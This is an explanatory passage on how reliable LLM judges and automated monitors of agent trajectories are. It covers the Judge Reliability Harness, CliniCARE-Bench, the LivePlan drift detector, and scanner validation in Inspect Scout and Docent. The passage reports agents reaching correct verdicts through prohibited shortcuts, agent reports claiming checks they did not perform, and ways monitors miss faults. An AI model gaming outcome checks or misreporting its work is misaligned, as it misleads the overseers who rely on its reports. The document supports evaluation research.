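The Judge Reliability Harness includes results for edited trajectories. Dev and colleagues took 16 cases from AgentHarm, two from each of eight categories such as fraud and harassment. A planning model chose which messages to change, and an editing model rewrote them one at a time, using a running summary to keep later messages consistent with earlier changes. One set of edits made the trajectory violate the rubric, and the other made it comply.

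| Judge | Corrected trajectories judged rightly | Violations judged rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 11 of 16 (68.75%) |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that Opus tends to miss subtle violations and Gemini tends to flag corrected trajectories. Sixteen cases are too few to support either claim. If Opus were equally good at both tasks, a gap as large as 15 to 11 would turn up about 17% of the time. Opus missed only three more violations than GPT-4o, and even if GPT-4o caught everything that Opus caught, a paired test on those three extra cases gives a p-value of 0.25. The best panel of three judges scored 90.6% overall, the same as GPT-4o or Llama alone.

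Reviewers also had to correct nearly all of the violations. The test therefore measures how well judges detect violations that a model drafted and a person corrected, and a larger version would take a lot of labour.

### What the record can settle

CliniCARE-Bench divides the work between code and a judge. Its agents search real, anonymised hospital records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and they must cite evidence. The benchmark has 750 cases. The possible verdicts are "yes", "no" and two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity.

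| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Did the agent retrieve the record it cites? | Code |
| Did it query every required table for the right patient? | Code |
| Does a policy citation point to real lines in a real document? | Code |
| Does the cited evidence support the claim? | Judge |
| Does the report cover every required finding? | Judge |
| Did the agent take a prohibited shortcut? | Judge |

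For the last question, the judge reads the report and the trajectory together. If the report says the agent checked the time of the scan, the agent gets credit only if the trajectory shows that check.

The code checks give identical results every time, but they settle only the easier questions. At least 98.5% of the record identifiers cited by each of the 16 systems were genuine, so this check barely separates the systems. The share of claims that the evidence supported varied more, from 87% to 97%. When the judge graded 200 reports a second time, it gave the same answer to 97.9% of the questions about required findings. Five judges disagreed enough on 16% of the process criteria for those criteria to be marked as contested, and clinicians had independently found the most disputed ones to be underspecified.

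Some of each system's correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone, which a check of outcomes would not catch. These verdicts accounted for between 4.8 and 14.8 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the system. Excluding them lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 72.7% to 57.9%, but GPT-5.5's only from 76.1% to 71.3%.

Requiring only that a system take no shortcuts is still a weak standard. In one case, the right verdict was "indeterminate" because nobody had tested the patient's abdominal fluid for infection. Three systems gave that verdict without taking a shortcut, but none of them met any of the five requirements for a proper investigation. Their verdicts still count as correct and free of defects under the benchmark's definition.

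Long trajectories may also need to be shortened or split before a judge reads them. Chatrath and colleagues cut each tool result to 12,000 characters, which may remove decisive evidence. They also split trajectories over about 500,000 characters into chunks and count a criterion as met if the judge finds support for it in any chunk. This makes false alarms about shortcuts more likely. If the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a shortcut in each chunk, the probability of a false alarm in a five-chunk trajectory is $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 10\%$.

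GPT-5.5 is the main judge, one of the three models that supplied the reference verdicts, and the system with the highest accuracy. A test with an independent judge could reveal any resulting bias, but Chatrath and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Drift in programming agents

Some monitors detect problems without using a language model. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which monitors an agent as it repairs software. LivePlan turns the agent's trajectory into a graph, with one node for each distinct action and edges that follow the order of events. It also reduces the trajectory to a sequence of phases: finding the bug, reproducing it, patching the code and validating the patch.

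Ten kinds of *drift* then appear as simple patterns in the graph. An edge back to an earlier node means the agent has repeated an action, and repeated loops mean it keeps cycling through the same actions. A missing phase means it has skipped part of the plan, for example by submitting a patch without validating it. More than seven consecutive steps in one phase count as stagnation. These checks take a few milliseconds and always give the same result for the same trajectory.

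A drift is a much weaker signal than a missing refund call, because looking at a file twice contradicts nothing. LivePlan found at least one drift in 78.3% of ordinary trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three models. Those models solved 50.1% of the tasks on average, so at least

$$78.3\% + 50.1\% - 100\% = 28.4\%$$

of the trajectories contained a drift and still solved the task. That is more than a third of all trajectories with a drift. The limit of seven steps is no sharp boundary either. The longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful trajectories and 7.6 in unsuccessful ones. LivePlan allows for this by blocking an action only for the more serious drifts, such as skipping validation, and otherwise just adding advice.

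Liu, Dehghan and colleagues don't measure how many of the alarms are justified or how many problems the rules miss, so their evidence is indirect. LivePlan can ask a stronger model for advice when a drift occurs. This raised success rates on SWE-bench Pro by 2.3 to 5.3 points more than asking every five steps. On tasks where the unaided agent had got the same result twice, the advantage was 0.5 to 3.2 points. The alarms seem to come at useful moments, but these results don't show that a drift is a reliable verdict on a trajectory.

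### Validating scanners in Inspect Scout and Docent

Evaluators can check a monitor on their own trajectories with existing tools such as Inspect Scout, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with Meridian Labs. Inspect Scout runs *scanners*, functions that search trajectories for things such as refusals or failed commands. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* makes validation a separate stage. One annotator is enough for an objective question, but a subjective one, such as whether an output was harmful, may need several.

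According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, the user labels some trajectories by hand and Scout compares the scanner's results with those labels. Scout reports precision (the share of alarms that are justified), recall, F1 and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of clean cases that the scanner passes. Balanced accuracy is the one to look at first, because F1 can be high even when a scanner flags almost every clean case. Mohammadi's smaller judge has an F1 of 0.85, but with 99% recall and 0% of clean cases passed, its balanced accuracy would be 49.5%, about the same as random guessing.

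Scout's rules for scanners that return several findings are lenient. Meridian Labs' *Validation* explains that a label passes if at least one finding matches the expected value, and that a missing finding counts as a negative. A scanner that reports three deceptions therefore passes if it is right about one, and a scanner that returns nothing passes every case where the expected answer is "no". Scout links findings to the messages they cite, so a reviewer can check each finding separately.

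Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, separates code from judgment much as CliniCARE-Bench does. In Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, database queries select and count items, and "reading steps" send each selected item to a language model. For the refund example, one query could list the episodes without a successful refund call. A reading step could extract what each closing message claims, and another query could return the episodes where that claim conflicts with the call record. Docent limits every query to 10,000 rows, so users should compare the number of rows with the number of episodes.

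Docent users can measure a judge's performance against human labels. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two trajectories is likely to report a difference even when there is no valid one. Giving the model two copies of the same trajectory would show how often this happens.

Which trajectories people label matters as much as the tool. Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes are faulty, and a scanner flags 40 episodes, 36 of them correctly. Someone who labels only the flagged episodes finds a precision of 90% but doesn't learn that the scanner missed 14 faults. Those 14 are spread over 960 unflagged episodes, and a random sample of 100 of these would contain none of the missed faults about a fifth of the time. Planted faults guarantee enough positive cases, but the label set should also include natural faults, because Mohammadi's judge handled the two so differently.

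The validation set should also include long trajectories. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), the guide behind the institute's pipeline, lists among its open questions how many cases a validation set needs and how fast a scanner's reliability falls as transcripts get longer. Until there are better answers, validating a scanner on episodes of twenty steps does not establish its accuracy on episodes of two thousand.
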